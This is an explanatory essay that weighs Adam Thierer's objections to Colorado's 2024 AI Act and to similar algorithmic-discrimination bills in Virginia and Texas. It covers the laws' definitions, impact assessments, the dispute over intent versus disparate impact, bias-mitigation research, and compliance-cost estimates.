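# Adam Thierer's critique of Colorado's AI Act and state algorithmic-discrimination bills

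## What Colorado's 2024 AI law required, and where Thierer stands

The Colorado AI Act, formally Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers about five weeks, from 10 April 2024 to Governor Jared Polis's signature on 17 May. Firms were to comply from 1 February 2026, but legislators delayed the date to June 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, so firms never had to comply with the original law. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that lawmakers had been working on a revision since the 2024 signing.

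Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has opposed the act since Polis signed it and has also opposed similar bills in other states. Much of his criticism is about what the act required firms to do before anyone had complained of harm.

The lead sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, gave bias as his reason for acting. He said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez's Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that many algorithms have biases "baked in" that can lead to discriminatory outcomes in hiring and housing applications. In Michigan Public's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024), Representative Brianna Titone, a House sponsor, gave the example of AI that favored people who were named Jared and had played lacrosse.

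The other complaint was secrecy. Matt Scherer, an attorney at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Michigan Public that people have very little insight into how companies use AI to decide who gets a job, a promotion or a mortgage. Representative Manny Rutinel raised both bias and secrecy in *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (Manny for Colorado, 2024), warning that "hidden and powerful algorithms" could carry past discrimination into the future. The act included some testing to address bias and some disclosure to address secrecy. In these statements, the sponsors argued from examples and gave no figure for how often such tools discriminate.

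Colorado based its law on a model shared with other states. The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez had agreed on common language with legislators in Connecticut. By February 2025, Dean Ball, a critic of these laws who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, had listed ten other states with substantially similar proposals, including Virginia and Texas. Ball attributed the similarities to a working group of state legislators under the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank with funding from large technology companies. The forum denied coordinating the bills.

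### Which systems and decisions the act covered

Almost all of the act's duties attached to "high-risk" AI systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance, or legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped in making the decision and could alter the outcome. A score that a manager read before deciding could therefore be enough to make a system high-risk.

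The act left out systems intended for a narrow procedural task, along with a long list of everyday technologies, from calculators and spreadsheets to spam filters. But the listed technologies were covered if someone used them as a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and so were chatbots. An article from the National Association of Attorneys General oversimplifies when it puts generative systems such as ChatGPT outside the act. Under the act's text, a recruiter who fed CVs to a chatbot and interviewed the people it recommended would have been using a high-risk system. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant without doing more, as did banks under equivalent supervision.

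The law addressed "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included age, race, sex, disability and religion, as well as limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. A tool that marks applicants down for being over 50 is an example of differential treatment. Differential impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, can occur even when a tool never processes the characteristic. For example, a tool that rewards unbroken employment may rank women lower without processing applicants' sex, because more women than men have taken time out to raise children. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, read the definition as apparently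 covering both kinds. A dispute arose over how far the definition went beyond existing civil rights law.

### What firms had to do

The act divided responsibility between developers, which build or substantially modify an AI system, and deployers, which use a high-risk one. Both owed consumers a duty of reasonable care, which meant guarding them against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that the firm knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. Rice and colleagues contrast this with proposals in California and the District of Columbia to prohibit such discrimination outright. They infer that Colorado probably did not impose strict liability, so a firm whose tool discriminated could still have met its duty by taking reasonable precautions. They also read both duties as covering only a system's "intended and contracted uses", but the statute limits only the developer's duty in this way.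 An employer that used a tool in a way its vendor never intended would still have had to use reasonable care.

Developers otherwise owed mostly information. Deployers had more to do, and some with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip part of it.

| Deployer's duty | When | Small deployers too? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Throughout | Yes |
| Risk management policy and programme | Throughout, with regular updates | No |
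| Impact assessment (a written review of the system and its risks) | At deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | No |
| Review to check that the system is not discriminating | Every year | No |
| Website statement on high-risk systems in use | Throughout, with periodic updates | No |
| Notice to the consumer | Before the decision | Yes |
| Reasons, correction of data, appeal | After an adverse decision | Yes |
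| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a small firm also had to avoid training the system on its own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and make available to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. Firms that sold AI got no exemption for being small. Any business offering AI for consumers to interact with, whether or not the system was high-risk, had to tell them it was AI unless that was obvious.

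### Enforcement and defences

Only the state attorney general could enforce the act. Individuals could not sue under it, though they could still bring claims under other laws. Scherer told Michigan Public that unions and civil society groups worried the act's enforcement was too weak. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. According to the text on FindLaw, the maximum civil penalty under that law is $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is elderly, and each consumer counts separately. An employer that failed to notify 300 applicants could therefore have faced penalties of up to $6 million, or more if any of them were elderly, though a court could have imposed far less.

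The law presumed that a firm had used reasonable care if it had carried out the tasks in its part of the act and followed any rules from the attorney general. The attorney general would have needed evidence to rebut that presumption. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, called this somewhat circular, since a company gets the presumption of compliance only by establishing that it complied. That criticism of the wording is fair, but the presumption would still have mattered where a firm's paperwork was in order and its tool discriminated anyway.

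The act also gave an affirmative defence to a firm that found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The firm had to prove this and show that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Rice and colleagues treat the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, as sufficient, but the defence clause in the Colorado General Assembly's text pairs it with an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A cautious firm would have followed both, or another framework at least as strict as the act.

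### An example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose the act is in force and a Denver company with 200 employees buys a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. A recruiter interviews the top 20. The ranking helps decide who gets an interview and can change the result, so it is a substantial factor in an employment decision, which makes the tool high-risk.

The vendor, as the developer, must give the employer a general statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses. It must also provide documentation that includes a high-level summary of the training data, the tool's limitations and discrimination risks, how the vendor tested it and addressed bias, and how staff should monitor the tool. As far as feasible, the vendor must also supply whatever the employer needs for an impact assessment. It must summarise on its website the high-risk systems it sells and how it manages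 their risks. It can withhold trade secrets.

The employer is too large for the exemption. It needs a risk management programme that sets out who looks for discrimination and how, and the programme must be reasonable for a company of its size. It then completes an impact assessment or pays a contractor to do so. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the company's response, the tool's input data and outputs, its performance metrics, and how the employer will inform applicants and monitor the tool in use. No official has to approve the assessment. The employer keeps the records for at least three years after it stops using the tool, and the attorney general can demand them.

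Suppose the annual review shows that the tool has been ranking applicants over 50 well below younger people with the same qualifications. Once the employer discovers that this is algorithmic discrimination, it has up to 90 days to notify the attorney general. If it also sends the vendor a credible report, the vendor then has up to 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knows is using the tool. Rice and colleagues note that the vendor's duty to alert the attorney general went beyond the Connecticut bill, and that industry objected, arguing that developers are badly placed to discover discrimination by their customers.

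Before the decision, the employer must tell the applicant that it is using the tool. This notice gives a plain-language description of the tool, its purpose, the nature of the decision, a contact and directions to the statement on the employer's website. Where it applies, the notice also explains the right under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of such profiling. If the applicant is rejected, the employer must then give the principal reasons, including how and how much the tool contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The applicant can correct an error, such as a missing degree, and can appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The employer does not have to show the applicant its impact assessment. Someone rejected by a small exempt firm might see more, because that firm has to share any comparable assessment from its vendor.

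### Thierer and "permissionless innovation"

Thierer has covered technology policy since 1991 and joined R Street in 2022 after twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to R Street's *Adam Thierer*. He has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation. His Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation* defines this as the view that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. The opposing view, the precautionary principle, puts the burden of proof on developers, who must first prove that their invention will cause no harm.

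Thierer does not mean by this that governments should stop regulating. In a 2017 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *Does permissionless innovation even mean anything*, he observed that the idea's defenders rarely want to abolish any law or agency, and that most of them mean something like "don't rush to regulate". In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the same blog, he compared the choice for AI to a red light or a green one, while allowing for many hybrids. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he wrote that precautionary policymakers in effect treat algorithms as guilty until proven innocent.

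Lawyers and economists call regulation ex ante when it imposes duties before anyone has shown harm, as a building code does, and ex post when it penalises or compensates for harm after it occurs, as when a tenant sues over a collapsed ceiling. In the hiring example, the impact assessment is ex ante because the employer must complete it even if the tool has never treated anyone unfairly. A lawsuit by one of the applicants over 50 under existing discrimination law is ex post. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that the ex ante approach was what made the Colorado-style bills new, since people could already take legal action over algorithmic discrimination.

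The comparison with a presumption of guilt only partly fits the Colorado act. The act required firms to look for foreseeable risks and document what they found, but they did not need a licence or have to prove their tools harmless. This makes the act one of the hybrids, though it leans toward ex ante regulation because a missing assessment was a violation even if no one was harmed.

Thierer would start with existing law. In Frazier, Thierer and Patja's *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, he complained that many state AI bills "put the cart before the horse". He suggested that officials first review existing civil rights and consumer protection law, work out which agencies need more resources, and then fill the gaps. This approach depends on somebody noticing the harm. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her has little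 reason to complain, so even a system that mostly acts after harm occurs may need some disclosure beforehand. That is a reason to require the act's notices, but a much weaker reason to require its annual impact assessments, which the applicant would never have seen.

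## Thierer's objection to vague terms and a new discrimination rule

A firm first had to work out whether the Colorado AI Act covered its software, and Thierer thinks the wording made this unclear. Thierer (2025), in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094*, told Virginia legislators that "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk" are "remarkably ambiguous" terms. The Virginia bill followed the same model as the Colorado act, so the complaint applies to both.

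### Which terms were vague

"Consequential decision" and "high-risk" are clearer than Thierer acknowledges. The act listed the sectors that "consequential decision" covered, and it defined "high-risk" using that term and "substantial factor". Most of the doubt is about "substantial factor".

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned in *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* that software for filtering out incomplete job applications might trigger liability, because the act did not specify how much an AI system had to contribute to a decision.

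The Colorado General Assembly excluded systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" from the act. Unlike the exclusion for spreadsheets and spam filters, this one applied even when the system was a substantial factor in a decision. A program that discards applications without a CV was therefore probably outside the act, even though it can change who gets an interview. If the vendor updates the program to also reject applications with an unexplained gap in employment, it is still looking for missing information, but it is also judging candidates, and it may reject more women than men. The task stops being narrow and procedural somewhere between the two versions, but the act gave no test for where.

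Even lawyers could misread the definition. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) joined the definition's parts with "or", although the act required all of them. Under the firm's version, any factor that an AI system generated would have counted.

Other states then gave the same phrase different meanings. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) had a narrower test than Colorado's. So did the first Texas bill, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed in December 2024.

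| Text | When an AI output was a substantial factor | The program that discards applications without a CV |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | It helped in making the decision and could alter the outcome | Probably outside, as a narrow procedural task |
| Virginia bill, January 2025 | It could alter the outcome and was the principal basis for the decision, without human review or meaningful human consideration | Outside, as a narrow procedural or preparatory task |
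| First Texas bill | The decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more than any other factor | Probably covered, since the bill had no exclusion for procedural tasks |

The differences among the three states' texts support Thierer's argument better than the vagueness of any one of them, because a vendor selling in all three states would have needed a separate answer for each about the same product. The R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* cites a 2024 survey that found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems in state proposals.

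The Virginia test's precision also made it easier to avoid. An employer could escape most duties by having a person give each score meaningful consideration. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called the bill so full of loopholes that it would have been almost meaningless in practice. The bill also had an ambiguity that Thierer does not mention in his testimony. It covered decisions about access to employment but defined a protected "consumer" as someone not acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a lawyer could have argued that it excluded job applicants.

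Thierer also told the legislators that firms would have to wait while officials interpreted the terms in "a highly politicized permitting process". The bill contained no such process. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment before using a high-risk system, but it wrote the assessment itself and needed nobody's approval. The closest the bill came to official approval was a list of qualified auditors, which the attorney general would publish. A deployer without an audit by one of them could still use its system, but could not claim the presumption that it had used reasonable care. Thierer also objected to language about releasing only products that are "in the public interest", but the bill used that phrase only in exemptions, such as one for scientific research. The committee proposed this version of the bill on the day he testified, so he may have prepared his remarks from an earlier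 one.

A defender of these laws can reply that their central duty, reasonable care, is an old legal standard, which courts have long applied to drivers, doctors and landlords without a statute listing every careless act. That is a fair reply about how a firm should behave, but Thierer's complaint was that a firm can't tell whether the law covers it. The standard is also predictable for drivers because courts have decided so many cases about driving. Small Colorado developers told legislators, in a letter the R Street Institute quoted in March 2025, that predicting the "foreseeable" risks of general-purpose AI is "essentially impossible". Rules from the attorney general could have settled cases like the employment gap, but probably not the question of which general-purpose AI risks are foreseeable.

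### Whether discrimination by AI was already illegal

Thierer doubts that legislators needed new terms. In a post about the Texas draft, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Consumer group finds flaws in ‘woke’ Texas AI bill*, he wrote that discrimination is "already flatly illegal" under state and federal law. He told Virginia to enforce its existing statutes and amend them where they don't cover algorithms. In a letter asking Polis to veto the Colorado bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) similarly complained that nobody had comprehensively analysed the gaps in existing law before legislators introduced the bill.

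Thierer is largely right about existing employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not require a rejected applicant to prove intent. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how such a case works. The applicant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs. Similar rules apply to housing and credit. At least one federal court has held that the vendor of an AI system can be liable for a hiring decision.

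A rejected applicant would struggle to take even the first step, because applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved and the employer holds the figures that would show a disparity. Most American employees have no right to know why an employer took action against them. In 2015 Amazon examined a screening algorithm it had built but not used and found that it penalised women's CVs. An applicant with one rejection letter could not have discovered this. The Reason Foundation observed that Colorado's sponsors had documented no case of statistical discrimination by AI in the state. The lack of documented cases could mean that they are rare or that nobody is in a position to see them.

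Telling applicants about the algorithm would solve only part of this. The Harvard chapter questions the value of notices and appeals because they offer relief to individuals but leave a biased system in place. It puts more weight on what the firm knows. If Amazon had used its tool without knowing about the bias, it could have argued that the tool was a business necessity and that it had no alternative. Once someone at the company knew, adjusting the algorithm was an obvious alternative. This is a reason to make employers examine their results even if applicants never read the assessment.

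Thierer pointed Virginia to two bills as examples of filling gaps. One would let a state office run programmes against AI fraud and abuse, and the other would require labels on AI-generated content. Neither would have helped a woman find out why software had rejected her.

In *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, published by the R Street Institute in April 2025, Thierer, Dean Ball and Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech group FIRE, also relied on a 2023 statement by four federal agencies that their existing powers apply to automated systems. Nine agencies made a broader pledge in 2024. Both commitments date from the Biden administration, but on 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. According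 to *Texas Two Step*, a note on the Texas bills by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the Justice Department had also issued a directive to narrow the use of disparate-impact liability.

The order repealed no statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can still enforce their own laws. But an applicant has to suspect the tool before suing, while a federal agency could investigate one on its own initiative. The order therefore weakens the claim that someone will enforce the law against unintended discrimination much more than the claim that such discrimination is already illegal. By Thierer's own method, states should fill this enforcement gap, though he could answer that they should do it by giving their civil rights agencies more investigators instead of making every deployer write assessments.

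### Results and intent

It is not clear that Thierer wants anyone to fill this gap. When Polis signed the Colorado bill, he complained that it regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", whereas anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct. Thierer called this "an astute observation" in his May 2024 article for the R Street Institute, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*.

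This claim is wrong about employment law, since Title VII has covered unintended effects for decades. It also fits badly with the argument that existing law is sufficient, because if Colorado's rule was new, existing law did not cover everything the act covered. The rule was probably only partly new. The act reached only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which suggests that legislators meant to borrow existing standards, but it applied them to sectors such as legal services, where disparate-impact law is less developed than in hiring, housing or credit.

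The same article has a second difficulty. A few lines after endorsing Polis, Thierer writes that regulators should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes" and leave the underlying models alone. Perhaps he means that officials should look for evidence in real decisions, after the fact, and punish only the people who meant to discriminate, which would make the two positions consistent. He does write of finding systems "being used to discriminate", which sounds deliberate. But the employer's tool in the earlier example ranks people over 50 too low without anyone having planned it. A regulator who cares about outcomes would act on those rankings, but one who requires intent would not. Thierer does not explain which he would choose, and most of the harm that worried Colorado's sponsors was unplanned.

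The Harvard chapter argues for judging an AI system by its results because they can be observed, while it is hard to say whose intent matters. The relevant intent could be that of the people whose past decisions are in the training data, the developers who chose the data, or the recruiter who used the score. About 82% of the discrimination-focused bills in the chapter's survey of state and federal proposals required some testing or auditing of outputs.

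A stronger objection than Thierer's is that an employer that finds a racial disparity and corrects for it may itself be accused of discriminating by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam because of racial disparities in the results, and the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white group of firefighters who sued. The chapter interprets the case narrowly, as allowing firms to redesign a tool before using it or change it for future applicants, but it concedes that the constitutional status of disparate impact has become uncertain. A firm under the Colorado act could have faced legal risk whether it corrected a disparity or left it alone.

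### What happened in Texas

Texas is a good test of how much intent matters to Thierer because legislators there tried both approaches within a year. An early draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact", almost exactly as Colorado had. Ball objected in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer* that this made companies liable even without evidence that anyone meant to discriminate. The bill Capriglione filed in December 2024 dropped the word "impact" but kept the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments.

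He replaced the bill in March 2025, and the new version became law in June and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 552.056* (FindLaw), no one may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent, so an employer whose tool unintentionally scores women lower does not violate the law.

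Such a woman could still sue under the state's older employment law, which allows disparate-impact claims. But the clause in Counsel Stack's *Texas Labor Code § 21.122* lists race, colour, sex, national origin, religion and disability, not age. An applicant over 50 could not rely on it, so "flatly illegal" is too strong for at least one group Colorado wanted to protect.

In Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, Thierer called the March version "a sensible course correction", but said its rules on content moderation raised "some red flags". After the House gave the bill final approval, he acknowledged in Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* that it had improved, but said it "still represents excessive regulation of AI commerce and speech" and that the issue belonged at the federal level.

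The discrimination clause is hard to call "excessive." Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* describes intentional discrimination as effectively illegal already, and Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, find that the law places very little burden on private businesses. The law's investigative powers are easier to criticize. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the attorney general can demand documents from both the developer and the deployer based on a single complaint that nobody has to verify. They expect the state to review many firms and punish few, partly because a firm gets 60 days to fix a violation. Thierer still thought the law went too far after Texas had conceded the point about intent and dropped the annual assessments, so intent was evidently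 not his main objection.

### Can firms remove the bias?

The R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret*, from August 2025, questions whether firms could comply at all. It argues that bias is inherent in systems that learn from massive datasets to predict the next word, and that training it away can skew their outputs in another direction. As an illustration, it cites a European Parliament statement about uncertainty over the EU's AI Act. That uncertainty, however, was about the legal interpretation of a provision on sensitive personal data, so it is not evidence about what engineers can do.

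Research on the technical question is more encouraging, though it also partly supports R Street's position. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave language models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

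That remedy is less reliable in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Overcorrection by developers, which R Street fears, would produce a bias in this direction, but the experiment did not establish the cause. When Karvonen and Marks neutralised the patterns inside the models that correlate with race and gender, the differences fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%.

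So firms can measure bias and often reduce it a great deal, which is roughly what a duty of reasonable care would require. The hiring results are also a reason to test a tool in the employer's setting, because a model that looked fair in the vendor's tests could become unfair once the employer adds instructions. The vendor may still have to fix it, since an employer renting a closed model cannot edit its internals.

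### The library analogy

In their April 2025 essay, Ball, Lukianoff and Thierer raise a different objection, that these laws threaten free speech. In their hypothetical, a bigot discriminates against a couple because of their race, and the authorities learn that books he borrowed from a library inspired him. The authorities fine the library and the publisher and confiscate the books. The three writers think it is equally wrong to punish an AI provider for what people do with its system's information.

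The analogy does not work for deployers, such as the employer who rejected the applicant. The employer corresponds to the bigot who turned the couple away, and everyone agrees that the law may punish the bigot. The one real difference is that the bigot meant to discriminate and the employer may not have, which brings the argument back to intent and has nothing to do with libraries.

Whether a developer resembles a publisher depends on its product. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot does, since it cannot know what each user will do. But Colorado limited a developer's duty of care to the intended and contracted uses of its system, so a chatbot company that neither designed nor sold its product for hiring had a good defence. The vendor of a hiring tool is more like a recruitment agency that draws up a shortlist, because it sells a judgement about a particular applicant to a customer who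 will act on it.

Capriglione's first Texas bill came closest to the library analogy. It covered distributors, firms that make someone else's AI system available on the market, and required them to withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they had reason to know that it broke the rules. That does look like ordering a library to take books off its shelves. The essay acknowledges that he had already abandoned that bill. Colorado's act had no equivalent duty.

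The remaining speech argument is a prediction about incentives. FIRE objects most to the "reasonable care" standard, and the essay predicts that developers who fear negligence claims will censor their models and avoid controversial answers. This is plausible for a general-purpose model, where the easiest protection against a lawsuit may be to give everyone bland answers. It is much less plausible for software that only scores loan applications, which produces no controversial answers.

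## Thierer's objection to impact assessments and compliance costs

Thierer's complaint about ex ante regulation applies more clearly to the Colorado AI Act's impact assessments than to its other duties. He also thinks such paperwork costs too much and hurts small firms most.

### What an assessment had to contain

The Colorado General Assembly listed seven items that the firm or its contractor had to cover, as far as the firm reasonably knew or could obtain the information. The right-hand column gives hypothetical answers for the Denver employer with the ranking tool.

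| Required item | What the employer might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose, uses, setting and benefits | Ranks applicants for sales jobs and saves recruiters time |
| Foreseeable risks of discrimination, and steps taken | May rank older applicants low; vendor removed graduation dates |
| Types of data going in, and outputs | CVs go in, a score from 0 to 100 comes out |
| Types of data used to customise the system | Records of past hires |
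| Any metrics of performance and limitations | Share of top-ranked applicants who did well at interview |
| Steps to inform people | Notice in the job advertisement |
| Monitoring and safeguards after deployment | A manager checks a sample of rankings each quarter |

An employer could complete all seven parts of the impact assessment without comparing how the tool ranks men and women. The act required the employer to include any metrics it used but did not prescribe one. It also let the employer choose the method for the separate annual review for discrimination.

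Colorado's act required a new assessment every year and after any substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, so a routine bug fix did not require one. The act reduced the work by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting an assessment written for another law if it was reasonably similar. The public could not get a copy under the state's open-records law.

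### Thierer's case for voluntary assessments

Thierer set out his position in June 2023, eleven months before Polis signed the act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Commerce Department, had asked for comments on "AI accountability policy". In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Thierer advised it to "encourage, but do not force" audits and impact assessments.

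Thierer accepted that impact assessments can build trust and help hold firms to their public promises. His main objection was that people disagree about the values an algorithm should serve and that most of those values are hard to measure, whereas the numbers in an accounting ledger either add up or they don't. He also warned that mandatory assessments could conflict with trade secrets and let politicians interfere with online speech, and that a slow certification process could keep useful products off the market.

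Thierer wanted the agency to build on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to bring developers and other groups together to agree on best practices. He also recommended public education about AI and expected competition to restrain careless developers.

Colorado later wrote the same framework into its law as one of the benchmarks for a firm's risk management programme. Thierer and the act's sponsors therefore disagreed less about what a careful firm should do than about whether the state should require it. If audits are voluntary, a firm with a badly biased tool has little reason to undergo one. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), a response to the same request, put the burden on designers and deployers to demonstrate that their products are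 safe and effective.

Measurement is also easier in hiring than the ledger comparison suggests, because an employer can count how many men and women a tool recommends. People will still argue about how large a gap is acceptable and how much of it qualifications explain. But Thierer asked regulators in 2023 to judge AI by its performance instead of its design, and these counts measure performance. Colorado's assessment was mostly description, so it fit that advice less well than a direct test for bias would have.

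### Why small firms would pay more

Thierer told Virginia legislators in January 2025 that probably only the largest technology companies could afford the lawyers and staff to comply. His argument rests on fixed costs, since a firm has to read the law, gather the vendor's documents and write the assessment whether it has 60 employees or 6,000. If this work hypothetically cost $20,000 a year, the smaller firm would pay about $333 per employee and the larger one about $3.33. When competing for the same customers, the smaller firm would have to recover a hundred times as much from each employee's work.

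Colorado's exemption for small deployers partly addresses this objection. A firm with 49 employees that met the other conditions would have paid nothing for assessments. However, hiring a fiftieth full-time employee would have added $20,000 to the firm's costs on top of the new salary. The relative burden would have been heaviest for firms just above the 50-employee threshold.

The argument works better for developers, who had no such exemption. Suppose the documentation for a hiring tool costs $30,000. A start-up with ten customers has to recover $3,000 from each, while an established vendor with 1,000 customers needs only $30 from each. But good documentation would also have reduced the work for every customer. Some costs would also have varied with scale. The standard for a firm's risk management programme depended partly on the firm's size, and the cost of notices and appeals would have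 risen with the number of applicants.

Small companies would pay the most in fixed compliance costs relative to their size, but the amounts could still be small. Thierer's evidence that they would be large is weaker.

### The Virginia bill and its veto

Virginia's House Bill 2094, from Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, required a similar assessment. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a deployer had to consider eight issues before using a high-risk system, and could cover several comparable systems in one document. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that the bill, unlike the state's privacy law, had no explicit relief for small businesses. The fixed-cost argument was therefore stronger against Virginia's bill than against Colorado's act.

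The only official estimate covered the state's own costs. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025) records that the attorney general's office expected to need at least two assistant attorneys general and a paralegal or investigator, at $425,475 a year from the 2027 fiscal year. Thierer cited this figure and predicted that the state would have to hire far more people. He was right to complain that no state agency had analysed the cost to businesses, but the salaries of three officials do not help to estimate it. Three people is also a small team for policing AI in hiring, lending and housing across a state, and does not look much like the "technocratic micromanagement" he warned of.

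After the legislature passed the bill, Thierer and his colleague Robert Melvin asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto it. In their letter of 20 February (R Street Institute, 2025), they repeated the arguments about paperwork and existing law and said the bill ran counter to the Trump administration's AI policy. They also warned of frivolous litigation and "potentially expansive legal liability". That warning is hard to reconcile with the bill's enforcement provisions, which Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) describes. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

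On 19 March 2025, Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* that compliance could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million.

Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025. He said in the *Governor's Veto* (2025) that many existing laws already protected consumers and that the bill would be "especially onerous" for smaller firms without large legal compliance departments. R Street made these arguments, but the Chamber of Progress and others had made them too, so the veto is poor evidence of how much Thierer influenced him.

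EPIC and Consumer Reports complained that the bill was too weak. It could have been both weak and costly to comply with. A cautious employer might have spent heavily on lawyers and assessments, while a less scrupulous one used the loophole for human review. A cost estimate that assumes every user of AI would comply leaves out employers of the second kind.

### Where the cost estimates came from

The $290 million came from the Chamber of Progress's own analysis. Kovacevich did not explain how many firms it covered, what each would pay, or over how many years. At $30,000 a firm, about 9,700 firms would reach the total, which is not absurd, but readers of his article could not check it. He added that each model update would trigger further costs, but under Colorado's definition, at least, most updates would not have required a new assessment. The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025),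 which also opposed the bill, put the annual cost for a small business between $10,000 and $500,000, a range too wide to be of much use to a legislator.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains his calculations in much more detail. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, he started from official estimates for California's privacy rules. California's economists expected a risk assessment to take a firm 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour. They estimated that the changes needed for automated decisions would cost between $21,874 and $32,810. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much. Rinehart then recalculated the totals as if all 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law had to comply, although the official middle scenario assumed half. He arrived at $8 billion to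 $12 billion over ten years for risk assessments and $31 billion to $49 billion for the rules on automated decisions.

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours risk assessments would take in the first year. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. He treats the higher answers as a sign that officials underestimate costs. But the answers are guesses that aren't based on experience with the forms, and ChatGPT's range includes the official figure. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and acknowledges that the costs might be justified. He names no funder for the work.

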